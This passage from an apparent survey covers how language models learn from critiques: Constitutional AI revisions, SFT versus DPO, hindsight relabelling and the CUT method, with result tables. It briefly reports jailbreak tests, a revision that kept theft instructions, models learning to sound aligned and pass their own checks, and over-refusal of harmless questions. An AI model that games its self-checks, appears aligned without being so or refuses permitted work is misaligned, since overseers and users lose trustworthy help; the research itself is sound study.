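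A second stage can also look good because the first used weak targets. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) attributes almost all the gains from reinforcement learning in popular pipelines to the use of a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5, for demonstrations and a stronger one, such as GPT-4, for judgements. Plain SFT on GPT-4's answers did better than the existing two-stage pipelines. This objection applies less to Constitutional AI because its reviser and its judge came from the same family of models.

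Two later experiments compared the stages more directly, but neither is conclusive. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on revisions, with and without a further round of DPO that used revisions as the preferred answers and first answers as the rejected ones. Both versions avoided harmful output on all ten test prompts, and both failed on five when the prompts were preceded by a jailbreak (text meant to make the model ignore its restrictions). Ten prompts are too few to detect anything but a large difference between the versions.

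In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported a very large difference between SFT and DPO. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on its own revisions under a 12-principle constitution and had a stronger model rate how well its answers followed the principles, from 1 to 5. The original model scored 1.68, the DPO version 1.70 and the SFT version 4.60. But they set the learning-rate multiplier twenty times as high for SFT as for DPO. The DPO pairs may also have offered little contrast, because the model can already see the constitution when it writes its first answers. In the main experiments, those answers scored about 4.55 before revision and 4.65 after. DPO could learn only from that small difference, whereas SFT could learn everything the constitution had contributed to the revised answers.

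### When a model writes its own targets

Bai and colleagues found that many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, even from the largest model in the original study, which had 52 billion parameters. In their example about stealing from a grocery store, the first revision calls theft unethical and illegal and suggests food banks. The third critique is that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, which it already does. The fourth is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although the conversation doesn't involve a child, and the final revision no longer mentions illegality. All four revisions are harmless, so the bad critiques did little damage in this example.

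The damage is greater when the principle doesn't cover the fault. *Contextual Constitutional AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a Mistral model that explained how to steal an iPhone and was then given a principle about misogyny for its critique. The model wrote that the charge was far-fetched, but it removed the supposed hint of gender bias and left the theft instructions in place. SFT on this revision would train a model to give those instructions. The revision requests in the grocery example were broad enough to make up for a faulty critique, but a request to remove misogyny gives the model no reason to change anything else.

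The same post reports disappointing results from a small test of the obvious remedy, choosing principles that fit. The model named no applicable fault in about 60% of cases, and one version of the method discarded all of those cases. After SFT, the model trained with that version withstood a jailbreak on five of ten prompts, compared with ten of ten for the model trained with random principles. The smaller dataset may explain the difference.

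The wording of the constitution matters too. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model by critique, revision and DPO under two different constitutions. One contained only principles that a language model had inferred from people's choices between answers. The other also drew on people's stated reasons and general values. Researchers read the answers to 100 provocative prompts and found harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of the first model's answers and 11% of the second's.

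A revision can also make an answer harmless but useless. Bai and colleagues found that their revisions were rarely evasive, and the wifi revision does give reasons. *Refuse without Refusal*, a 2026 study of safety training, suggests that the form of such targets strongly affects how often a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous. Its experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 safety examples. The model answered 24% of these questions when the targets only stated a refusal, and 71% when they gave only the reasons for not helping. Targets with both gave 36%, so adding reasons to a stock refusal helped much less than replacing the refusal with reasons. With all three kinds of target, the model complied with at most 3% of harmful requests.

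The model does not always follow the instructions to critique or revise. In the original study, the helpful assistant occasionally wrote a critique when asked for a revision, or the reverse, so the researchers added worked examples to the prompt. Hugging Face did the same to stop revisions from opening with phrases such as "sure, here is a revised response". Bevan used both worked examples and automatic filters, but some commentary remained. After SFT on such text, the model may mention a revision to a user who has seen no earlier answer.

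Errors that the critic and the reviser share are harder to filter out. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer, especially in small models. It also notes that self-criticism cannot supply a fact the model lacks, whereas a human critic could.

Models may also be too lenient towards text they take to be their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), as cited in *Cross-Context Review* (2026), found an average "blind spot" of 64.5% across 14 open models, which failed to correct errors in their own output that they did correct when the same errors appeared as someone else's. Constitutional AI asks for the critique in the same conversation as the answer, which makes this leniency more likely. The evidence is mixed, though. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following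 Revision* (2026) reports little or no such bias in four models when a program could check the correction. The bias is clearest when models judge the quality of free-form text, and judging harm is closer to that than to corrections a program can check.

Training on revisions might make flaws harder for the critic to catch. When Bell and colleagues put their fine-tuned models back into the *Reflect* pipeline, the final answers were sometimes worse than those from an ordinary model. They suggest that the fine-tuned models had learned to sound aligned, for instance by naming principles, and so passed their own checks without a rewrite.

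### Small models and legal rules: rewriting only

Some later studies test critique and revision without training a model on the revised answers. They show whether a model can produce good training targets, but not what it would learn from them.

Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs*, gave 90 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all with their refusals removed. The two models based on Llama improved most when they revised their answers. The better of the two, which had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, produced no harmful revisions in several categories. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to notice the harm, and some of their critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful answer. The ordinary Llama model tended to find the problem but add warnings and leave the dangerous content in place. All four could recognise harm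 fairly well in multiple-choice tests, so recognising harm and criticising it in an open-ended answer seem to be different skills.

Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026), in *Statutory AI*, replaced the general principles with articles of the French penal code. A classifier first assigns each prompt to one or more of five themes, such as fraud or discrimination. The model then answers, criticises its answer using the articles for the assigned themes, and revises it once. The researchers compared this method with four rounds of Constitutional AI on 1,000 adversarial prompts that fell under the five themes. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-5 judged harmful.

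| Model | First answer | Constitutional AI | Statutory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 | 14.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 57.3 | 14.9 | 5.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6 | 29.5 | 21.8 |

The legal version did better with every model and took less than half as long per prompt, but the law may not be the reason. Delage and colleagues selected relevant articles for each theme, while Constitutional AI drew its principles at random, which can cause mismatches like the one in the iPhone example. Their revision prompt was also much stricter, ruling out anything that could encourage harm, even indirectly or in a fictional setting, which adversarial prompts often use. A fairer test would give both methods the same revision prompt and equally relevant principles. Delage and colleagues leave open whether the model needs the full text of the articles or only the name of the theme. Their method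 also doesn't cover harms outside its five themes, while broad principles can at least be applied to them.

### Small models: training on the rewrites

In *Constitution or Collapse*, Zhang (2025) carried out both stages with Llama 3-8B. Zhang first used a public dataset to train the model to follow instructions. The model then revised its own answers to harmful questions and was trained on 10,000 of the resulting conversations. For the second stage, the model wrote pairs of new answers, GPT-4o chose the less harmful answer in each pair, and Zhang applied DPO to 5,000 of these pairs.

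The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in conversation, fell from 6.05 to 5.46, with most of the loss in the second turn. Zhang compared only the starting model with the final one, so it is unclear which stage caused either change.

The final model also collapsed in some answers, wishing the user a great day, offering further help, and then repeating variations of the same farewell. Zhang traced this to the supervised data, where many revisions contained strings of repeated emojis. The model had apparently learned to repeat emojis and then began repeating whole sentences too. None of the critiques had asked for emojis, so the revisions were not faithful to the critiques, and SFT passed this flaw on to the model.

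Zhang concluded that self-improvement, like reasoning, may emerge only in larger models. Hugging Face's results are evidence against a simple size limit, because a 7-billion-parameter model trained on revisions from a similar procedure lost no helpfulness. Its MT-Bench score rose slightly, from about 6.25 to 6.38, when revisions made up a modest share of the training data. Hugging Face used a capable existing assistant, guided by worked examples, to write the revisions, and mixed them with a full dataset of ordinary conversations. The model that wrote Zhang's revisions had only brief instruction training, and Zhang's supervised stage used revisions alone. Clean data and enough ordinary examples may therefore matter more than the number of parameters.

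Zhang tested the first of these explanations in a follow-up project, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*. Zhang used GPT-4o-mini to remove emojis, repeated sentences and broken endings from the revisions, and later from the answer pairs, instructing it to leave the meaning and any refusal unchanged. Training then ran smoothly. During DPO, the margin between better and worse answers grew from 0.02 to 0.38, and entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is, fell only slightly.

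These signs are encouraging but indirect. The margin can grow even as the text gets worse, as in the Suez example. Zhang had prepared tests of repetition, helpfulness and resistance to attack, but had not yet run them on the new model.

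## Hindsight relabelling: changing the instruction instead of the answer

Hindsight relabelling keeps a model's answer and changes the instruction to one that the answer fulfils. If a user asks for an eight-line poem and the model writes six lines, the poem becomes a correct answer to a request for six lines. The model trains on its own text, with no reviser who might overlook the critique or add stray emojis. But the new instruction has to fit the answer, and for some mistakes no useful instruction does.

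### A missed shot as a successful one

Hindsight relabelling comes from reinforcement learning for robots. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) explains it with a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right side. The shot earns no reward, but it would have scored if the net had been further to the right. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy receives a goal along with the current situation, so it can learn from this shot as a success at a different goal.

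In a toy problem, the policy starts with a row of bits and flips one at a time, and its only feedback is whether the row matches a random target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so it will almost never hit the target by chance. Relabelling stores a second copy of each attempt, with the row it actually reached as the target. A standard algorithm solved the problem for up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. Relabelling also enabled a simulated robot arm to learn to push, slide and lift objects, which it could not learn otherwise.

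Relabelling is safe in these problems for two reasons. The new goal always matches what happened, because a program can read the final position of the bits or the box directly. The box also moves the same way whatever goal the arm was given, so an off-policy algorithm can reuse the attempt under any goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues kept a copy of every attempt with its original goal as well, and results got worse when relabelled copies outnumbered the originals by more than eight to one.

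### Asking for a wrong answer

*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model's instruction as its goal. Its method, Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR), alternates between sampling and relabelling. During sampling, the model answers questions under the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". During relabelling, a script checks each final answer against the known solution. If the answer is wrong, the script changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem", and the model trains on this new instruction paired with the wrong answer. In use, the model is always instructed to give a correct answer.

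For the Suez question, HIR would keep the answer "1859" and change the instruction to ask for a wrong answer. The new instruction is accurate but not very informative. A better one is hard to find, because no sincere question has "The Suez Canal opened in 1859" as its correct answer. The six-line poem is easier to relabel because it is a good response to a request for six lines.

The loss has three parts:

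loss = supervised loss + α × contrastive loss + β × entropy loss

The supervised part is the SFT loss under the new instruction. The entropy part keeps the model's answers varied, so that the next sampling phase explores more possibilities. For answer y_i in a batch of examples, the contrastive part is

contrastive loss = −log [ p(y_i | prompt i) / sum over k of p(y_i | prompt k) ]

where each prompt consists of an instruction and a question. DPO compares two answers to one prompt, whereas this term compares one answer under many prompts. It has the same blind spot as DPO, since halving the answer's probability under every prompt leaves the loss unchanged. The supervised part makes up for this by raising the answer's probability under its own prompt.

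Zhang and colleagues tested HIR on 12 reasoning tasks from BigBench, a large collection of language-model tests, using the small model FLAN-T5-large. They compared it with PPO (a common reinforcement learning algorithm), SFT on the dataset's correct answers, and final-answer RL, which trains the model only on its own correct answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with averages calculated from the individual task scores.

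| Method | All 12 tasks | Tracking 5 objects | Tracking 7 objects | Other 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26.8 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 30.0 |
| PPO | 34.7 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 39.5 |
| Final-answer RL | 56.2 | 15.6 | 10.0 | 64.9 |
| SFT on correct answers | 64.1 | 17.0 | 13.4 | 73.9 |
| HIR | 67.7 | 61.2 | 42.6 | 70.8 |

Final-answer RL is the most useful comparison because it discards the wrong answers that HIR relabels. HIR scores 11.5 points higher, but more than half of that lead comes from two tasks about people swapping coloured balls. Guessing would give 20% and 14% on these two tasks, and the other methods did no better. On the remaining ten tasks, SFT on correct answers did better than HIR, as one might expect, since SFT trains on the solutions and HIR's only feedback is whether an answer was right.

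The results on the ball tasks may also be unstable. A smaller model trained with HIR scored 36.8% with five objects but 68.3% with seven, the harder version, where it beat the larger model. HIR also depends on more than the new instructions. Without the entropy term, accuracy on a geometric shapes task fell from 90.3% to 47.2%. The researchers did not test HIR without the contrastive term, so it's unclear how much the new instructions achieve by themselves.

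### Putting the feedback in the prompt

The labels in HIR carry one bit each, but a prompt can hold a whole critique. *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) moves towards using that room by placing two answers and their ratings in one sequence, such as a question followed by "Bad:", a poor answer, "Good:" and a better answer. The loss covers the answers but not the feedback words. At inference, the prompt ends with "Good" and the model generates the answer.

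Because the two answers are often similar, the model could lower its loss by copying the first instead of learning what makes the second better. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues randomly hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens during training. Human judges preferred the resulting summaries to those from SFT in 44% of comparisons and preferred the SFT summaries in 28%, with the rest tied. Against reinforcement learning from human feedback, the figures were 45% and 31%. The method did slightly worse than SFT for small models and better for larger ones.

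These experiments used fixed templates based on ratings, not critiques of individual answers. The more descriptive templates added little over plain "good" and "bad" labels. Judges preferred the model trained with the descriptive templates in 15% of comparisons and the one trained with the plain labels in 11%, and called the other 74% ties.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, trained on full critiques. Their feedback-conditional policy aims at the distribution

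p(answer | prompt, feedback) ∝ p_start(answer | prompt) × p(feedback | prompt, answer)

where p_start is the starting model and the last factor is the chance that a critic would give this feedback to this answer. Suppose a model gives the right date in 20% of its answers, and a critic calls 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones "accurate". The products are 0.18 and 0.08, so among answers called accurate, 69% are right. A model that matches this distribution will be right 69% of the time when its prompt contains the word "accurate".

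This is also the best policy in the derivation of DPO if β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the chance of favourable feedback. Nobody can calculate that chance for a human critic, so Luo and colleagues use the ordinary SFT loss with the critique added to the prompt:

loss = −log p(answer | prompt, critique)

Every sampled answer becomes a target, whether it is good or bad, and the critique in its prompt is the one it actually received.

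The formula reweights answers that the starting model can already produce, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero, however favourable the feedback. If the model never writes 1869, this method has no training target containing that year, whereas a reviser could take it from the critique. Luo and colleagues hope that the model will combine what it learns from different critiques. After seeing one program criticised as correct but slow and another as fast but wrong, it might write one that is both correct and fast. They compare this to image generators that can draw a banana surfing after seeing bananas and surfers only separately. Their experiments do not isolate this effect.

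### How the feedback-conditional policy performed

Luo and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model without instruction training, and used OpenAI's GPT-5-nano as the critic. In the first, offline stage, the model wrote eight answers to each question, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect answer for critique. In the second, online stage, the model answered with favourable feedback in its prompt, then trained on its answer paired with a new critique. For example, if the feedback in the prompt described a clear solution but the critic called the answer muddled, the model learned to associate that answer with "muddled".

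The offline baseline was rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains only on correct answers. The online baseline was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table gives average percentage accuracy on five mathematics tests and three tests of general reasoning.

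| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Rejection sampling | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Feedback-conditional, offline | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Rejection sampling, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Feedback-conditional, offline then online | 38.7 | 47.8 |

The full method roughly tied with the best baseline in both areas. Almost all of its gain in mathematics came from the online stage, while the offline stage alone did slightly worse than training only on correct answers. So the evidence supports repeated practice with new critiques more than learning from a fixed set of criticised answers.

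The comparison with GRPO is limited because GRPO learned from GPT-5-nano's scores to keep the test like-for-like, even though a program can check the answers to mathematics problems. The tie therefore shows only that the critic's words were about as useful as its scores. Luo and colleagues present their method as needing no verifier or data filtering, but they used correctness to choose the offline answers.

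Putting feedback in the prompt also caused a new training failure. When the favourable feedback included praise for conciseness, answers kept getting shorter during the online stage and training became unstable, so the researchers removed all feedback about length.

### Keeping bad answers apart

A model trained on bad answers must learn to give them only when the prompt contains bad feedback. Luo and colleagues tested this on 500 mathematics problems by varying the feedback in the prompt. Accuracy was 68.5% with wholly favourable feedback and 17.1% with wholly unfavourable feedback, compared with 63.8% for the model before this training. The model had learned to distinguish the two kinds of feedback, and training on bad answers did not push its accuracy under favourable feedback below its starting level.

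The separation was less clean for mixed feedback. Accuracy fell to 61.1% when the prompt described the answer as correct but verbose, and to 53.9% when it described the answer as correct and clear but with unnecessary code. Both figures were lower than before training, even though both prompts asked for a correct answer. Unnecessary code may have been more common in wrong answers, which would have taught the model to associate the two. A developer would have to choose the feedback in the prompt carefully.

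*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* warns that models trained with critiques in their prompts may also learn to follow a critique even when it is wrong.

Marking failures as failures may also waste what is good in them. In *AgentHER*, Ding (2026) trained language-model agents on 3,000 failed attempts at tasks on websites and 5,000 at tasks with software tools. Adding "the following attempt failed" to the prompt improved success by less than one percentage point over using the failures with no label. Giving each attempt a new goal that it had met improved success by 12 to 18 points. For example, an agent that compares seven suppliers and finds none under the price limit has still made a correct comparison, so the comparison can become the new goal.

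### Finding an instruction that is true

Relabelling is easiest when an instruction consists of separate requirements. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, check each requirement with a program or a judge model and delete the ones the answer missed. If the model writes 150 words when asked for a formal email in French under 100 words, the method drops the word limit. The answer then satisfies the new instruction, as long as the checks are right, but the new instruction is easier than the original. The method therefore trains on both versions of the instruction and, as training proceeds, increasingly favours answers that missed few requirements. The same answer counts as a success under the new instruction and a failure under the old one, so the model in effect learns a preference between instructions.

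For open-ended goals, a model has to infer what the attempt achieved. In Ding's pipeline, one model writes the new goal, and a second model from a different developer must confirm that the attempt met it. This check and a filter for attempts with serious errors together reduced the share of false labels from 5.9% to 2.9%. Training on both the relabelled failures and the successes raised the success rate on new tasks by 7.6 to 11.4 points over training on the successes alone.

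### Relabelled robot rollouts

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, again applied the idea to robots, this time ones that follow written instructions. In one example, a robot told to put a green container in a bowl puts a roll of tape there instead. A vision-language model, which can take video as well as text as input, processes video of this attempt, or rollout, and generates the instruction "put the tape in the bowl".

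Hindsight relabelling addresses a weakness of GRPO, which learns from differences within a group of rollouts and so learns nothing when all of them fail. Under the new instruction, some of the rollouts succeed and others don't, so GRPO can learn from the group. The robot continues to train on its original task at the same time.

The vision-language model can be wrong about what happened, so Xu and colleagues give it a list of the objects in the scene and let it answer "Nothing" if the robot touched none of them. A separate query then judges every rollout in the group against the new instruction, with "unsure" counting as half a success. Removing any one of the object list, the "Nothing" option or the "unsure" option made training less efficient. The researchers also cap the loss from relabelled groups to limit the effect of a bad label. Some errors still get through, and in one case the model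 said the robot had poured out a wine bottle when it had not.

The changed instruction causes a second problem, because the robot chose its movements while following the old one. *Hindsight policy gradients*, a 2017 paper, introduced hindsight to this type of reinforcement learning, and Xu and colleagues take the exact correction from it. For each step, the correction uses the ratio

p(action | observation, new instruction) / p(action | observation, old instruction)

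and multiplies the ratios for that step and all earlier ones. The median ratio for a single step was 0.94, which is harmless, but multiplying 0.94 by itself 100 times gives 0.002. In the robot data, the median product was about 2 in a trillion, so most of the data had almost no influence. Xu and colleagues therefore use only the current step's ratio. This introduces some bias because it ignores how the old instruction affected earlier steps, but the exact correction did worse than GRPO without any relabelling.

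In simulation, the method took 6 training steps to reach the level where GRPO stopped improving after about 30, so it used roughly one-fifth as many rollouts. On a physical robot arm, success at the green-container task rose from 0% to 56% after 160 rollouts, compared with 22% for GRPO. That experiment had only one training run per method, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Fewer rollouts don't mean proportionally less computation, since the vision-language model took about 155 seconds per training step on eight high-end processors.

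Further tests indicate that the content of the labels matters. Random rewards, which also create differences within a group, helped little. Paraphrasing the original instruction also helped little. When the task was to close a microwave door, the success rate was 94% with the correct labels and 0% with the same labels shuffled among groups of rollouts.

However, relabelling did not work as a replacement for reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues adapted HIR to one set of the simulated tasks by training the robot to imitate its own relabelled rollouts. After 20 training steps, the robot succeeded 1.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% with GRPO and 29.1% with their own method.

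The robot's failures also have to be varied for relabelling to help. In the microwave task, the initial policy never closed the door but sometimes pulled it open or put a mug inside. Xu and colleagues suggest that practising these actions gave the robot knowledge of the microwave and the door that it could then use for the original task. With GRPO alone, the robot kept reaching for the same mug in nearly the same way, and relabelling those attempts would have taught it little about doors.

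## One set of critiques trained five ways

The studies described so far used different models, data and tests, so it is hard to tell whether a method or its setting produced a result. In *Reasons to Reject?*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023) trained the same models on the same 1,317 critiques in five ways, including SFT on revisions and DPO with the revision preferred to the original. They started from LLaMA2-13b, Meta's open 13-billion-parameter model, and its chat version, which Meta had already trained as an assistant.

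The critiques came from a dataset that *Shepherd* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) had collected to train a critic model. For about $8 per example, professional reviewers read a question, a correct answer and a candidate answer, and described any errors in the candidate. One candidate, a recipe for home-made clay, called for "baking power", and the reviewer pointed out that the recipe needs baking soda. Because the reviewers could see a correct answer, their critiques should be more reliable than most.

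Most of the questions in the data came from collections that test arithmetic, logic or common sense, but the main test of the trained models used open-ended requests of all kinds. The candidate answers came from existing datasets or from other models, such as the much larger LLaMA-65B. They were therefore off-policy for both starting models, and the critics never saw the mistakes these two models tend to make.

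The five methods differ in what they put in the prompt and what they train the model to produce.

| Method | Prompt in training | What the model learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Critique prediction | Question and original answer | The critique |
| Hindsight | Question and critique | The original answer |
| SFT on revisions | Question | The revision |
| DPO | Question | The revision in preference to the original |
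| Contrastive Unlikelihood Training (CUT) | Question, with and without critique | The original answer without its faulty tokens |

SFT on revisions follows ILF, and the DPO variant follows *Constructive Large Language Models Alignment with Diverse Feedback* (2023). CUT was the new method.

### How CUT finds the faulty words

CUT uses the critique to identify which tokens of the original answer are wrong, so it doesn't need a revision. The tokens that deserve the criticism should be more likely when the model is conditioned on that criticism than when it is conditioned on praise.

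The model reads the finished answer twice, once with the true critique in the prompt and once with a false, favourable one. CUT marks a token as faulty if

p(token | question, true critique) > λ × p(token | question, false praise)

where both probabilities also depend on the preceding tokens of the answer. The constant λ is at least 1, and a higher value marks fewer tokens.

The example answer is "The Suez Canal opened in 1859 and is about 193 kilometres long." The true critique is that the date is wrong, and the false one is that the answer is accurate. The probabilities below are invented, and λ is 1.2.

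| Token | With true critique | With false praise | First minus 1.2 × second | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opened | 0.80 | 0.82 | −0.184 | No |
| 1859 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.420 | Yes |
| about | 0.33 | 0.30 | −0.030 | No |
| 193 | 0.50 | 0.52 | −0.124 | No |

The word "about" shows why λ is useful. It happens to be slightly more likely with the true critique, so CUT would mark it if λ were 1.

For an answer of N tokens, the contrastive part of the loss is

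loss = −(1/N) × [ sum over unmarked tokens of log p_t + sum over marked tokens of w_t × log(1 − p_t) ]

Here p_t is the probability of token t without the true critique in the prompt, and w_t is a positive weight. The unmarked tokens get the ordinary SFT loss. If, for simplicity, p_t equals the probability with false praise and w_t is 1, the term for "1859" is −log(0.60), or 0.511. It falls to 0.105 if training lowers the token's probability to 0.10. SFT on the same sentence would raise that probability instead.

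The term for marked tokens comes from *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019), which penalised tokens that had already appeared so that models would stop repeating themselves. When a conventionally trained model always chose the most likely next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. CUT keeps the penalty but uses the critique to select the tokens.

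The unlikelihood penalty pushes down a marked token's score (the logit, which the softmax converts to a probability) in proportion to p, the token's current probability. DPO lowers log p for the worse answer, which pushes down each token's score in proportion to 1 − p. At a probability of 0.02, these factors are 0.02 and 0.98, before any weights. The unlikelihood penalty therefore fades as the mistake becomes rare, which is when Ren and Sutherland found that pushing down most damages the rest of the distribution.

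The contrastive loss doesn't include the year 1869. Its penalty spreads the lost probability over the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities, so the model will write 1869 more often only if that year is already a likely alternative.

CUT also has trouble with omissions, because a missing sentence has no tokens to mark. Most critiques in the summarisation study by Scheurer and colleagues were about missing content. If the critic overlooks an error, the error will probably stay unmarked, and the model will learn to imitate it.

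The other part of CUT's loss, hindsight training, teaches the model to produce the flawed answer when the prompt contains the true critique. This prepares the model for the comparison. Without it, a model given the critique "the canal opened in 1869" might correct the date. The token "1859" would then become less likely with the true critique, and CUT would fail to mark it.

### SFT against DPO on the same revisions

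The main test was AlpacaEval, a set of 805 open-ended prompts. GPT-4 compares the tested model's answer to each prompt with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the win rate is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins. Xu and colleagues also trained models to summarise and measured ROUGE-1, the overlap in single words between a model's summary and a reference summary.

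| Training | AlpacaEval, from base | AlpacaEval, from chat | ROUGE-1, from base | ROUGE-1, from chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | 81.09 | | |
| SFT on revisions | 4.01 | 79.31 | 28.51 | 39.21 |
| DPO | 3.11 | 83.22 | 11.31 | 33.90 |
| Hindsight | 10.22 | 36.67 | | |
| CUT | 61.06 | 90.73 | | |

On AlpacaEval, SFT scored higher than DPO when training started from the base model and lower when it started from the chat model. The first difference is only about seven of the 805 prompts, and both models lost at least 95% of their comparisons. The second is 3.9 points, or about 31 prompts. If the two win rates were independent samples, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.9 points, so DPO's lead from the chat model is probably real.

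It would make sense for the ranking of SFT and DPO to switch between the base model and the chat model. The base model can barely act as an assistant, and SFT at least gives it examples of answers. DPO only widens the gap in likelihood between two answers, which does little for a model that would write neither. The chat model already answers well, so it has less to gain from examples and may become less polished by imitating them. SFT on revisions left it slightly worse than before.

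Summarisation is an exception to this pattern. SFT won by 17 points starting from the base model and by 5 points starting from the chat model, even though the chat model could already write a summary. ROUGE may favour SFT, since it rewards particular words and SFT raises the probability of particular words. DPO could improve a summary in ways that a reader would notice but ROUGE doesn't measure.

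The comparison therefore gives no general ranking of SFT and DPO. Which one does better depends on the starting model and on the task or the way of measuring success. The comparison also tested each loss only by itself, and running SFT before DPO might have helped the base model most.

### Who wrote the revisions

The model being trained wrote its own revisions of answers that came from elsewhere. This was a severe handicap for the base model, which had never learned to follow instructions but had to read a question, an answer and a critique and then write a better answer.

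The insult-deletion test by Scheurer and colleagues suggests how badly models can revise text. At about 6.7 billion parameters, the instruction-trained version of GPT-3 succeeded only 5.4% of the time, less often than the plain version. A 13-billion-parameter model from 2023 was probably better than both, but it is unlikely to have revised text reliably without further training.

Unlike Scheurer and colleagues, Xu and colleagues did not measure the revisions' fidelity to the critiques. A low score for SFT on revisions could therefore mean that the revisions ignored the critiques, or that the model learned little from revisions that followed them. The same doubt applies to DPO, because a preference pair is mislabeled if the revision is no better than the original answer.

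A weak reviser would explain the low scores from the base model, but not the rest of the table. Hindsight training uses no reviser, yet it reached only 10.22 from the base model and cut the chat model's win rate by more than half. The chat model should also have been a much better reviser than the base model, but SFT on revisions did not improve it.

The reported scores for SFT on revisions are identical for the two starting models on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning (ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU). Two different models are very unlikely to match on all three, so this may be a copying error. It doesn't affect the win rates directly, but it makes small differences in the SFT rows harder to trust.

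### Why CUT was so far ahead

Starting from the base model, CUT beat the next-best method by 50.84 points. This suggests that it matters which words of an answer the loss treats as wrong, which neither corrected demonstrations nor preference pairs control. SFT on a revision gives the model no information about the error, and DPO adjusts the probability of every token where the two answers differ. CUT used no revisions, so its lead is not evidence for either corrected demonstrations or preference pairs.

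When Xu and colleagues removed the contrastive part of the loss, the scores fell to exactly those of hindsight training, as expected, since only hindsight training remained. The contrastive part therefore accounts for all of CUT's advantage over hindsight training. It both penalises the marked tokens and trains the model to produce the rest of each answer from the question alone. Because the experiment removed both at once, it can't show how much of the gain came from finding the errors.

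The size of the gain is also puzzling. Adding the contrastive part to hindsight training raised the chat model's AlpacaEval win rate from 36.67 to 90.73. The critiques concerned mistakes in 1,317 answers, mostly to reasoning problems, while AlpacaEval contains requests for recipes, letters and advice. Better reasoning seems unlikely to explain a 54-point gain on such prompts.

Changes in style or length might explain more of it. If a critic judges an answer incomplete, the only token CUT can mark may be the one that ends the answer. Penalising that token would make the model write longer answers. This is a guess, but it matters because GPT-4 tends to judge longer answers as better.

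Xu and colleagues trained on complete critiques in the hindsight runs too, so keeping the whole critique was not enough by itself for good results. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* orders training methods by how much of the critique they preserve, from feedback in the prompt at one end to preference losses at the other. In this comparison, hindsight training, which puts feedback in the prompt, did better than DPO, a preference loss, when starting from the base model but far worse when starting from the chat model.

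### How far to trust the GPT-4 judge

AlpacaEval's judge agrees fairly well with people. *RainbowPO* (2024) reports that AlpacaEval's developers checked the judge against 20,000 human annotations. But a model can raise its win rate by writing longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for this by fitting a statistical model of the judge's choices and estimating what the judge would have chosen if both answers had been equally long. The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

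The win rates in the table above have no such correction. Even a correlation of 0.93 across many models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison of two training methods that may have changed answer length in different ways.

The choice of judge also affects the scores. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* reports that GPT-3.5 had a win rate of 19.3% against a GPT-4 model when that GPT-4 model was the judge, 16.7% when Claude 3 Opus was, and 28.9% when Mistral Large was, but the ranking of models was surprisingly stable. A different judge would therefore probably still put CUT first, but the differences of one to four points between SFT and DPO could easily change. The absolute figures are now only of historical interest because text-davinci-003 has become a very weak opponent.

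### Rounds of new critiques

Xu and colleagues also ran CUT in rounds. The chat model answered new questions, GPT-4 criticised the answers, and CUT trained the model on those critiques before the next round. The answers were now on-policy, so the critiques addressed mistakes that the model really made. Its win rate rose from 81.09 to 91.68. (The text and the table disagree about the first round, so the final figure is the safer one to use.)

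This is less than one point, or about eight prompts, above the 90.73 that CUT reached with the fixed set of critiques. On-policy critiques thus brought little visible benefit, though a model that already wins nine comparisons out of ten has little room to improve on this test. GPT-4 was also both critic and judge. A model trained on its critiques may learn its preferences as well as its corrections, and AlpacaEval scores don't show how much each contributed.

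### Later tests of the ingredients

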